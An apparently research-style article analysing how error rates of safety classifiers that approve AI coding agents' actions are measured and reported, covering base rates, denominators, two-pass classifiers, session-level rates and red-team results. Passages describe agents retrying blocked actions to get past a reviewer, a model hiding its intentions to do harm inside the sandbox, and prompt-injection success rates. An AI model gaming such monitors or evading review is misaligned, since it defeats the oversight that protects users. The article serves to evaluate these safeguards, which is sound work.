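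Axelsson noticed a similar weakness in the largest evaluation of intrusion detectors of his day, run for the US defence research agency DARPA on simulated network traffic. Detection rates fell sharply for new attacks, but false alarm rates did not rise to match. He suspected this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background traffic. If so, the evaluation could not show how the detectors would react to unfamiliar harmless traffic. He could not check because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data.

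Reweighting by base rate cannot correct for such differences. An evaluator who knows the error rate for each kind of action and how common each kind is in deployment can recalculate the FPR and recall as weighted averages before applying the formula. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a sample of actions from the deployment itself.

### How the denominator can reverse a ranking

Suppose that two classifiers rule on the same 100,000 benign and 100 dangerous actions:

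| | False blocks | Correct blocks | FPR | Recall | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 200 | 20 | 0.2% | 20% | 91% |
| Classifier B | 400 | 90 | 0.4% | 90% | 82% |

A has the lower FPR and B has the lower FDP. Both rates measure false blocks, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either classifier as having the lower rate of false blocks.

A has a lower FPR because it blocks fewer actions of both kinds, safe and dangerous. If B waived half of its blocks at random, it would make 200 false blocks, the same as A, but 45 correct ones, more than twice as many as A. A's lower FPR is therefore no real advantage. Axelsson used randomized detectors for this kind of sanity check, though he didn't advise anyone to build one.

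Comparing the harm from misses and false blocks, as in the previous section, leads to the same conclusion. B is better than having no classifier if a miss does more harm than 400 / 90, or 4.4, false blocks. A is better than having none only if a miss does more harm than ten false blocks. B is better than A if a miss does more harm than 2.9 false blocks, since its 200 extra false blocks stop 70 more dangerous actions. Having no classifier is therefore best below 4.4 and B is best above it, so A is never the best choice.

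If both classifiers face the same traffic, the base rate can't change which one has the lower FDP. FDP increases with FPR / recall multiplied by the number of benign actions per dangerous one, and that number is the same for both. FPR / recall is 0.01 for A and 0.0044 for B, so B has the lower FDP. Comparing FDPs can mislead when they come from test sets with different base rates. At a base rate of 10%, A would have an FDP of about 8%, which would seem far better than B's 82% at a base rate of 0.1%.

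Even when two classifiers are tested on identical traffic, some combined measures can rank them differently as the base rate changes. Brabec and colleagues show this for the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It also happens with the published figures for auto mode. On a balanced test set, the first pass alone would have an F1 score of 92.5% and the full classifier 90.5%. At one dangerous action per thousand benign ones, the first pass would score 2% and the full classifier 28%. Someone who chose between them by F1 on a balanced set would pick the first pass, which makes 8,500 false blocks where the full classifier makes 400.

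### ROC and precision-recall curves

Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator blocks actions that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the FPR. Across all thresholds, a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the FPR, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Choosing between the curves therefore means choosing whether to measure false blocks as a share of benign actions or as a share of all blocks.

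*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) explains that a ROC curve can look too good when benign cases are plentiful, because a large change in the number of false positives then changes the FPR only slightly. If the running example had 800 false blocks instead of 400, its point on a ROC plot would move right by 0.4% of the axis width, which is hard to see, but precision would fall from 17% to 9%.

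*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows the same effect in a simulation with two data sets. Each had 1,000 positive cases, but one had 1,000 negatives and the other had 10,000. The ROC curves were identical. At one point on the curve, the classifier found 500 positives in each set, along with 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the other. About 75% of its positive verdicts were right in the balanced set, compared with about 25% in the other.

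But the ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich proved that, for a fixed data set, each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other with the same counts of true and false positives and negatives, except where recall is zero. They also proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, so is its precision-recall curve.

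ROC and precision-recall analysis can rank two classifiers differently when the classifiers' curves cross and evaluators compare only the areas under them. Davis and Goadrich constructed an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One classifier had the smaller ROC area (0.813 against 0.875) but the larger precision-recall area (0.514 against 0.038). That classifier put more than half of the positives at the very top of its ranking, which raises the precision-recall area much more than the ROC area.

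Many researchers have concluded from arguments like these that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever one class is rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this claim is wrong. They found it in 424 papers, 167 of which cite no source for it. Their first theorem shows that the two areas are closely related, since each can be calculated from an average over thresholds set at the score of each dangerous action. The ROC area is 1 minus the average FPR at these thresholds, and the precision-recall area is 1 minus the average FDP.

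McDermott and colleagues' second theorem covers the case where a classifier ranks a benign action just above a dangerous one and a developer corrects the order. The area under the ROC curve rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking this happens. The area under the precision-recall curve rises more if it happens near the top. So the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter in use, and the rarity of the positive class isn't enough to decide it. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when misses are especially harmful or when nobody knows yet how harmful each kind of error is. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are much worse than misses, as in choosing which molecules to put through expensive trials.

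They also warn that the precision-recall area favours groups in which positives are common. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by this area improved the ranking within the 5% group and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, worsened it within the 1% group. On real data sets, where the groups' base rates differed less, the effect was mild and the results were mixed. A company that tunes one guardrail for several products might want to check for this effect, since dangerous actions are unlikely to be equally common in all of them.

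This reply doesn't affect the argument about the curves. A precision-recall curve at the deployment base rate still shows what share of blocks will be wrong, which a ROC curve doesn't show directly. The area under either curve isn't a particularly good measure for a guardrail classifier. Because misses are harmful, McDermott and colleagues' advice favours the ROC area. But with a thousand benign actions for each dangerous one, only thresholds with a very low FPR are usable, and Brabec and colleagues point out that the ROC area can mostly reflect thresholds nobody would use. It seems more sensible to decide what FPR is acceptable for the product and compare the classifiers' recall at that FPR.

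Precision-recall areas from different data sets aren't comparable either. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a heart condition, makes this point about average precision, a standard summary of the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 at any base rate, but Saito and Rehmsmeier note that a random ranking scores the base rate. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a balanced set but very good at a base rate of 0.1%.

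The ROC area doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on which cases are in the test set. Saito and Rehmsmeier retested MiRFinder, a program that looks for microRNA genes. Its ROC area was 0.992 on a test set whose negative cases were shuffled versions of real sequences, and 0.772 on candidates from a worm's genome. The worm data also had a lower share of positives, but that doesn't affect the ROC area, so the different cases must account for most of the fall. RNAmicro had the lowest ROC area of the five programs tested on the first set and the highest on the worm data.

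A classifier that outputs only yes or no gives a single point on a ROC or precision-recall plot. Some evaluators draw a curve anyway by joining the point to the corners of the plot with straight lines. This is valid on a ROC plot, but on a precision-recall plot it can greatly overstate the classifier's performance. In an example from Davis and Goadrich with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, straight lines gave an area of 0.50 when the correct value was 0.031.

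### What happens when attacks surge

Base rates also change over time. The tenfold rise in attacks considered earlier cut the FDP from 83% to 33%. If dangerous actions rise a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000 a day, and the benign actions and recall stay the same, the classifier makes 8,300 correct blocks and the same 400 false ones. The FDP drops to 4.6%, while 1,700 dangerous actions get through.

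Axelsson doubted that attacks would ever become common enough to affect his calculations, and suggested that they might have to make up 30% or more of events. By his own formula, that seems much too high. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000 and a detection rate of 70%, half of all alarms would be real once intrusions reached 0.14% of events. That is 70 times his assumed base rate, but a single automated attack could plausibly produce that increase.

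A short surge in dangerous actions can distort an average for a long time afterwards. If one day in a 30-day month has 10,000 dangerous actions and the others have 100 each, the classifier makes 12,000 false blocks and about 10,700 correct ones that month, so the monthly FDP is 53%. An administrator who relied on that figure would trust blocks too much on the 29 ordinary days, when 83% of blocks are wrong, and far too little on the day of the surge.

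A surge is also likely to change the mix of dangerous actions, since attackers tend to repeat the same attack. If the additional 9,900 actions are copies of one attack that the classifier recognizes, it blocks them all, so recall rises to 99.8% and the FDP falls to 3.9%. If it doesn't recognize the attack, it blocks none of them. The log of denials would then contain 400 false blocks and 83 correct ones, the same as on any other day, even though 9,917 dangerous actions went through.

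## Deciding which actions enter the count

In the running example, the classifier checks every action the agent attempts, but real products seldom work this way. Coding agents read and search files constantly, and having a language model approve each read would be slow and expensive and add very little safety. Anthropic says that in auto mode, fixed rules allow most actions without sending them to the classifier. OpenAI's Auto-review likewise doesn't review routine work inside the sandbox.

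An evaluator can therefore count every action that the agent attempts or only those that the classifier judges. Suppose that the agent in the running example also reads 900,000 files, and that the product allows these reads without consulting the classifier:

| | Judged actions only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 100 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
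| FPR | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| FNR | 17% | 17% |
| FDP | 82.8% | 82.8% |

Counting the reads makes the FPR ten times lower, although the user sees the same 400 false blocks. The FDP stays the same because the classifier can't block an action it never evaluates. The FNR also stays the same, but it would have changed if any of the unevaluated actions had been dangerous.

The two counts are related as follows:

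FPR over all actions = FPR over judged actions × share of benign actions that the classifier judges

recall over all actions = recall over judged actions × share of dangerous actions that the classifier judges

The formula for converting an FPR into an FDP works with either count, as long as the base rate, FPR and recall all use the same one. Mixing the two counts is an easy mistake. An evaluator who took the base rate from a log of all actions (0.01%) and the FPR from a test of the classifier (0.4%) would calculate an FDP of 98% instead of the correct 83%.

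These relations assume that the product allows everything the classifier doesn't judge, which isn't always true. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's "deny" rules block actions in every mode. In every mode, Claude Code also withholds automatic approval from commands it recognizes as deleting critical directories, and by default the classifier doesn't review them. Counting such a command as a classifier miss would be wrong, because another safeguard handles it. An FDP for the whole product should also include blocks made by fixed rules.

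### Auto-review's two approval rates

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

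The seven denials are 0.97% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. Trębacz and colleagues report matching approval rates of 99.1% for actions that needed review and 99.93% for all actions; the small difference in the first is probably due to rounding. The second rate depends mainly on the share of actions that the sandbox allows without review. Even a reviewer that denied every request would have an "effective approval rate" of 92.8%, because that share of the actions never reached it.

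For someone deciding whether to switch from manual approval, it is more useful to compare the 720 times that Codex would have interrupted the user with the three times that it did. This is a 240-fold reduction, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report.

We can't calculate an FPR or an FDP from the snapshot, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the seven denials were mistakes. If all seven were correct, both rates would be zero. If all were wrong, the FDP would be 100% and the FPR would be about 1% of reviewed actions, assuming that nearly all the approved ones were benign. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials, but that doesn't show whether those denials were correct, since an agent can also find another route after a mistaken one. Trębacz and colleagues say they measured the reviewer's acceptance rate against requests that users had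 approved, but the 0.9% it denied would be an FPR only if a user's approval proved that an action was benign.

If the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous requests, as it did in one of OpenAI's synthetic tests, the seven denials in the snapshot imply that at most about eight of its 720 requests (1.1%) were dangerous. If the reviewer caught a smaller share of real dangerous requests, there could have been more.

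Changing the sandbox can change the first approval rate even if the reviewer stays the same. OpenAI advises users who see too many mundane requests to widen the boundary with narrow rules, such as one that allows a particular test command. If such rules let 360 of the 713 approved requests run without review, the reviewer would deny 7 of the remaining 360 requests, or 1.9%, and appear twice as strict as before. The denials would still be 0.07% of all actions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings.

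The choice of cases also affects the reported miss rates. On synthetic examples, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads). The second figure covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. According to a footnote, including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, which raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%.

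Trębacz and colleagues defend the narrower figure by saying that the reviewer allowed most of the additional misses because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, it would be better to relabel those cases as benign than to drop whole categories. Allowing them would then be scored as correct, and the dangerous deletions would stay in the count.

All of these recall figures describe actions that reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that hides its intentions might do harm inside the sandbox, where its actions don't go to the reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems that approve shell commands, but left out Auto-review because most of the harms in its benchmarks would not reach the reviewer under the default sandbox settings. Auto-review's recall over all the dangerous actions in those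 benchmarks would therefore be low, however good its judgment. That figure would fairly describe how much the reviewer protects files inside the sandbox, but it would understate the protection Codex provides as a whole, because the sandbox itself prevents other harms, for example by keeping the network off by default.

### The same test with and without unjudged actions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published the counts needed to calculate the rates both ways. In April 2026, they tested auto mode on AmPermBench, which has 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each prompt asks the agent to do one of four chores: delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. Some prompts name the exact target, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The simulated environments contain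 similarly named items that the agent must leave alone.

For each prompt, a fixed list sets out what the user authorized. A language model compared the agent's actions with the list and labelled each one safe or unsafe. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 93 lay outside the classifier's scope:

| | All 253 actions | 160 judged actions | 93 unjudged actions |
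|---|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| False blocks | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Misses | 115 | 64 | 51 |
| Correct allows | 89 | 47 | 42 |
| FNR | 81.0% | 70.3% | 100% |
| FPR | 19.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| FDP | 44.9% | 44.9% | undefined |

Leaving out the unjudged actions makes auto mode look better at stopping dangerous actions and worse at allowing benign ones. The rates can only move in these directions because auto mode allowed all of the unjudged actions. The FDP is 22 of 49 blocks either way.

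The relevant FNR for a user who wants to know how much protection auto mode gave on these tasks is 81.0%, because a dangerous action does the same damage whether the classifier approved it or never received it. The 70.3% figure is more informative for the classifier's developers, since they can't improve its judgment of actions it doesn't receive. Even a perfect classifier with the same scope would have let through 51 of the 142 dangerous actions, for an FNR of 36%.

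Widening the classifier's scope would also have drawbacks. If it did as well on the 93 unjudged actions as on the others, it would make about 15 more correct blocks and 13 more false ones, and judging each action would take time. Whether the wider scope is worthwhile depends on how harmful the additional misses are, which the counts don't measure.

Ji and colleagues left out read-only actions because they are irrelevant to permission decisions. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it raises the FPR. If the agent had also made 1,000 reads and auto mode had allowed them all, the FPR over all actions would have been 22 / 1,111, or 2.0%, instead of 19.8%.

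This is one reason not to compare the 19.8% or the 31.9% with Anthropic's 0.4%. Another is that the tasks are much harder. Ji and colleagues stress that AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets close together. They see the gap between their results and Anthropic's as a sign that error rates depend on the workload, not as a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. The FDP also doesn't apply to ordinary use, since 56% of the counted actions were dangerous.

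Combining the four chores hides large differences between them. When the agent was deleting stored files, 1 of 7 blocks was a mistake, compared with 13 of 14 when it was restarting services. Ji and colleagues report an FPR of 29.5% for restarting services, but their counts of 13 false blocks and 27 correct allows give 13 / 40, or 32.5%. They seem to have divided by all 44 actions in that group, including the four dangerous ones. The error is small here only because few of the actions were dangerous.

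### Benchmarks that leave different cases out

Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of an Anthropic model. One of their benchmarks has 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool does something harmful that the command doesn't reveal. Each has a "safe twin" with the same request, files and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the command that would complete the task in 4 of the 102 safe twins (3.9%). Wu and colleagues count only that command, so any other harmless commands the agent issued, blocked or not, don't affect the rate.

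Auto mode's false positive rate could therefore be reported as 0.4%, 3.9%, 19.8% or 31.9%. The figures differ partly because the tasks and the classifier model differ, and partly because each denominator includes different kinds of harmless actions. All four are valid, but only the 0.4% figure comes from ordinary use.

Another of their benchmarks, SABER, has a denominator that includes cases in which there was nothing to block. Of its 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode, and only 19.7% did when the same agent ran with no approval check. In the other four-fifths of those unchecked runs, the agent either attempted nothing dangerous or didn't succeed. The 14.8% is therefore not comparable to the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported.

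Dividing 14.8 by 19.7 suggests that about three-quarters of the harm still occurred with auto mode on. This estimate is rough because the agent ran inside Claude Code in one case and in SABER's own software in the other. Calculating an actual FNR would require counting the dangerous commands the agent attempted in each run.

Comparisons can also go wrong when two classifiers judge different subsets of the same test. *Ajar* (2026) compares several defences for AI agents on the same candidate actions. One of them, auto mode, isn't available separately from Claude Code, so the researchers had to get the agent to propose each action and then record auto mode's verdict. The agent never issued some of the actions, and auto mode's score leaves those out.

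Suppose another defence judges 100 dangerous actions and blocks 80, while auto mode judges only 80 of the same actions and blocks 60. Their recalls are 80% and 75%. If the missing 20 were so plainly dangerous that the agent refused to propose them, the other defence probably blocked them all. Each defence would then have blocked 60 of the 80 actions that both judged, so both would have a recall of 75% on those actions. The fairest comparison uses only the actions that every defence judged, with a note on how many were left out and why.

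### Rates for one stage and for the whole classifier

The second pass of auto mode's classifier runs only on actions that the first pass flags. Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation used three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 actual tool calls that Claude Code made in the course of Anthropic employees' work. The second was 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

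| | FPR on 10,000 real calls | FNR on 52 real dangerous actions | FNR on 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second row gives the end-to-end error rates, which cover both passes together, not the second pass alone. To calculate the second pass's own error rate on benign actions, we divide by the number of benign actions that reach it. If all 10,000 real calls were benign, the first pass flagged about 850 of them, and the second pass kept about 40 of those 850 blocked, or 4.7%.

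This 4.7% is a conditional rate because it applies only to actions that the first pass has flagged. It is nearly twelve times the end-to-end FPR, but a user should care about the end-to-end FPR, since the second pass could not have blocked the other 9,150 calls. Multiplying the first pass's FPR by the conditional rate gives the end-to-end FPR: 8.5% × 4.7% = 0.4%.

For dangerous actions, the recalls of the two passes multiply in the same way. The first pass catches 93.4% of the real dangerous actions, and both passes together catch 83%. The second pass therefore upholds 83 / 93.4, or 89%, of the dangerous actions that reach it and releases the other 11%. Adding the two miss rates, 6.6% and 11%, would slightly overstate the total, because the 11% applies only to actions that the first pass caught. On the synthetic attempts, the second pass releases about 4%.

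The second pass cannot correct the first pass's misses, so improving the second pass alone could not bring the end-to-end FNR on the real dangerous actions below 6.6%. The first pass's false blocks matter less because the second pass reverses about 95% of them, which is why Anthropic could instruct the first pass to lean towards blocking.

The base rate also differs greatly between the two passes. In the running example, 0.1% of the actions that the first pass checks are dangerous, compared with 1.1% of those it flags for the second pass (about 93 of 8,593). A test of the second pass alone should use actions that the first pass flagged. Ordinary traffic would contain too many easy cases, which would make the second pass look better than it is.

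The published rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52 actions, since three would give 5.8% and four would give 7.7%. The 17% rate is close to 9 of 52. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it doesn't say so. Either way, 52 actions are too few to give a precise rate.

Anthropic also does not say whether the 10,000 real calls include those that skip the classifier in normal use. Suppose that 70% of benign calls skip it. If the 10,000 calls are a sample of everything the agent did, with skipped calls counted as allowed, then the classifier judged 3,000 of them, and its 40 false blocks would give an FPR of 1.3% over judged calls. If the sample includes only calls that the classifier would judge in normal use, the FPR over everything the agent does would be 0.12%.

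Anthropic might also have run the classifier on all 10,000 calls, including those that would normally skip it. The 0.4% would then be neither the product's error rate nor the classifier's error rate on the calls it normally checks. For a task with 500 benign actions, including those that skip the classifier, the first reading gives two false blocks on average and the second gives 0.6. Anthropic could have settled the question with one more sentence about how it selected the calls.

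### Rates from flagged sessions

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model scored each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

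Both percentages divide by flagged sessions. To get a rate over all sessions, we would also need to know how often the pipeline flags a session in each mode:

sessions with flagged harm / all sessions = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

Anthropic published only the second factor. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 in each, 63 of the flagged manual approval sessions and 24 of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful. But if it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, the counts would be 63 and 72, and auto mode would be worse. That might happen if auto mode sessions run longer, giving the pipeline more to flag. If the pipeline instead flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the published figures suggest. Neither calculation includes harm that the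 pipeline failed to flag.

The percentages also depend on what triggers a flag. If the pipeline flags dangerous attempts even when auto mode blocks them, those sessions enter the denominator without adding harm to the numerator. A more sensitive pipeline that flagged twice as many auto mode sessions would halve the 2.4% without preventing any harm, if all the added sessions were harmless. Users also mostly chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

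Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) mentions that the sessions were flagged, but reports that manual approval was "more than twice as likely" as auto mode to result in unrequested harm. The figures only compare shares of flagged sessions, not how likely each mode is to cause harm. Anthropic makes nearly the same claim when it presents the figures as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. The claim may well be true, and the experiment with paid testers supports it, but the flagged sessions add fairly little evidence unless the pipeline flags sessions in both modes at similar rates.

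### Rates from earlier misses and earlier catches

Selection also complicates the tests by Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then retested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

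The 50% gain is a share of the attacks the old version missed, and the 2% loss is a share of those it caught, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the ratio of gains to losses. Suppose the old version missed 12% of 1,000 attacks, the rate Anthropic gives for the shared and unseen sets together. The new version would catch 60 of the 120 earlier misses and lose about 18 of the 880 earlier catches, a ratio of about three to one rather than 25 to one. It would miss 78 attacks, or 7.8%, which is still a substantial improvement.

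With the same two percentages, a classifier that already missed few attacks would now miss more. If the old version missed 20 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 10 of those but miss about 20 that the old one caught, raising the total missed from 20 to 30. The total would stay the same if the old version's false negative rate (FNR) were about 3.8%. A reader who sees only "caught half of the attacks it previously missed" can't tell whether the classifier improved.

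Anthropic reports 7% for both sets after the change, slightly below the calculated 7.8%. The difference could come from the rounding in "about half" and "about 2%", or from including the shared attacks, which Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier. The unseen set is better evidence of how the classifier would handle new attacks, but Anthropic didn't publish separate miss rates for it.

Some of the changed verdicts may also be due to chance. A language model can give different verdicts on the same input, so even an unchanged classifier might catch some attacks it missed the first time, but it would probably also miss about as many that it had caught. If the unseen set was reasonably large and had a starting FNR close to 12%, chance probably doesn't explain the imbalance between 60 gains and 18 losses per 1,000 attacks.

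Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates, but it raises the question of whether a classifier should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. The answer affects all of these counts. Suppose an agent writes a harmful script and then tries to run it, and the classifier allows the first action and blocks the second. The FNR is 50% if the labelling rule counts both actions as dangerous and 0% if it counts only running the script, even though the classifier behaved the same way and prevented the harm in both cases.

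## Counting by action, request, session or user

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and each one the classifier judges is another chance for a false block. The same verdicts therefore give a low error rate per action and a much higher one per session. Counting by user can change the rate again.

### From one action to a whole session

Suppose that a session contains n benign actions that the classifier judges, and that its errors are independent, so a false block on one action doesn't change the chance of another. The classifier allows each action with probability 1 − FPR, and allows all n with probability (1 − FPR)^n. This gives:

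P(at least one false block) = 1 − (1 − FPR)^n

At an FPR of 0.4%, the results are:

| Benign actions judged in the session | Average number of false blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 500 | 2 | 87% |

A vendor could truthfully report that its classifier allows 99.6% of benign actions, while a user whose sessions each contain 200 judged actions sees a false block in more than half of those sessions.

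The rate per session rises as sessions get longer, even if the classifier stays the same. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If users respond by handing over longer tasks, and sessions grow from 50 judged actions to 200, the share of sessions with a false block would triple. A reader who saw only the rate per session might think the classifier had got worse.

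### Why false blocks cluster

Errors within a session are rarely independent, because the actions share a user, a set of instructions and a code base. If nobody has told the classifier that a repository is trusted, it may block every push to that repository. An agent may also respond to a block by trying nearly the same action again.

At this FPR, sessions of 100 benign actions average 0.4 false blocks, whether or not the blocks are clustered. But when several false blocks fall in the same session, fewer sessions have any, so the formula usually overstates the share of sessions with a false block. That share could in principle be as low as 0.4%, if the classifier blocked everything in a few sessions and nothing in the rest, or as high as 40%, if no session had more than one false block.

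If each false block has a 50% chance of being followed by another on the next action, false blocks come in runs of two on average. An FPR of 0.4% then means about one run for every 500 benign actions. About 18% of sessions with 100 actions would contain at least one false block, compared with 33% if the errors were independent.

Clustering also makes auto mode far more likely to reach three blocks in a row and return to manual approval. If errors were independent, about six of every million sessions of this length would have three false blocks in a row. In the clustered example, a quarter of the runs reach three blocks, so about 5% of sessions would return to manual approval.

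Variation in session length has a smaller effect. If half of all sessions have 10 judged actions and half have 190, the average is still 100, but about 29% of sessions would contain a false block instead of 33%. An evaluator with labelled session logs can avoid these problems by counting the affected sessions directly. Readers who have only a published rate per action can use the formula, but the true share of affected sessions is probably no higher than its result.

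### Retries of the same action

Suppose an agent tries to push to its company's repository, and the classifier wrongly blocks it twice before allowing a third attempt. Counting attempts gives two false blocks out of three benign attempts, while counting distinct actions gives one benign action that the classifier delayed but did not prevent.

The number of attempts matters for the classifier's workload, but for the user it is more useful to know how many distinct actions the classifier wrongly blocked at least once, and how many of those never went through. Two attempts can count as the same action if they would have the same effect on the same target, even if the agent reworded the command. A safer alternative with a different effect is a new action. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, and many of those solutions are probably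 new actions. A retry the user has approved needs its own label, because consent can turn a dangerous action into a benign one.

Retries matter even more for misses. If an agent attempts the same dangerous deletion four times and the classifier blocks three of the attempts, recall is 75% per attempt but zero over distinct actions, because the files are still deleted. A classifier with a recall of 83% per attempt would block all four attempts only 47% of the time if its verdicts were independent. Verdicts on nearly identical commands probably agree more often than that, but retrying still raises the agent's chance of getting through. OpenAI stops a run after repeated denials partly to reduce the chance that Codex will game the reviewer.

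Retries can also distort the FDP. In the running example, suppose the agent retried each of the 83 correctly blocked actions twice and the classifier blocked every retry. The log would contain 249 correct blocks and 400 false ones, and the FDP would fall from 83% to 62% even though the classifier had not improved.

### What Gusto's 10% can show

At Gusto, 10% of sessions included a denial, which allows a rough test of the formula. According to Vorwerck, the figure comes from an analysis by the company's AI developer tools team.

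If the FPR was 0.4%, every denial was a mistake and the errors were independent, each session would need about 26 judged actions for 10% of sessions to contain a denial. That is plausible for a coding session, but so are many other numbers. If only half of the sessions with a denial contained a false one, each session would need about 13 actions. If every denial was false but they came in runs of two, as in the example above, each would need about 53. If sessions averaged 100 judged actions, the same 10% would fit an FPR of about 0.1%.

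Vorwerck gives neither the number of judged actions nor labels for the denials, so the figure is only a block rate per session and can't be used to test the formula. At least some of the denials seem to have been correct. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that when auto mode stopped him, the agent had been drifting from his original request. But we can't estimate the share of correct denials from a favourable comment in a vendor's customer story.

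A heavy user can encounter denials often even if only a small share of sessions include one. Martin Emde of the Gusto team had started 2,425 sessions since December, or roughly 70 a week. If 10% of his sessions included a denial, he would have about seven such sessions a week.

### Scoring misses by action or by trajectory

A dangerous run often contains more than one dangerous action. An evaluator can score each action separately, or score the whole trajectory, which is the record of everything the agent did in one run. With a recall of 83% per action and independent errors, the results are:

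| Dangerous actions in the trajectory | Classifier blocks at least one | Classifier blocks all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 97% | 69% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 57% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 39% |

If misses cluster, both columns move back towards 83%.

The "at least one" column is the right measure if a single block ends the danger, either because the harm needs every step or because the block alerts someone who stops the agent. The "all of them" column is more relevant if each action does damage by itself and the agent continues after being blocked.

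OpenAI used the more generous method for one of its evaluations of Auto-review. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, Trębacz and colleagues counted a trajectory as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, and reported a recall of 96.1%. The 90.3% recall for overstepping instructions in the same table is a share of individual cases, so the two figures aren't comparable. If each MonitoringBench trajectory contained three dangerous actions and the errors were independent, a recall of only 66% per action would produce 96.1% per trajectory.

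Counting any rejection as a catch also gives the reviewer credit for its mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly denies 0.9% of benign requests, and each trajectory sends it one dangerous action and 20 benign ones. Even if it never recognized a dangerous action, it would "catch" about 17% of these trajectories. An evaluator can correct for this by counting only rejections of dangerous actions, or by reporting how many entirely benign trajectories contain a rejection. OpenAI instead published the trajectory recall alongside a per-action approval rate, which makes the reviewer look good on both measures.

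Misses can also become more common as a session goes on. In the experiment with paid testers, the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic found no such decline for auto mode. One recall figure therefore seems reasonable for a whole auto mode session, though not for a human reviewer's session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether auto mode's misses cluster.

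Repeated attacks can be counted by attempt or by scenario. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded, or 5.83%. Those successes could have come from as few as 5 scenarios or as many as 42, so between 7% and 58% of the scenarios worked at least once. That share matters more than the 5.83% if an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. No attempt succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models even without permission checks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

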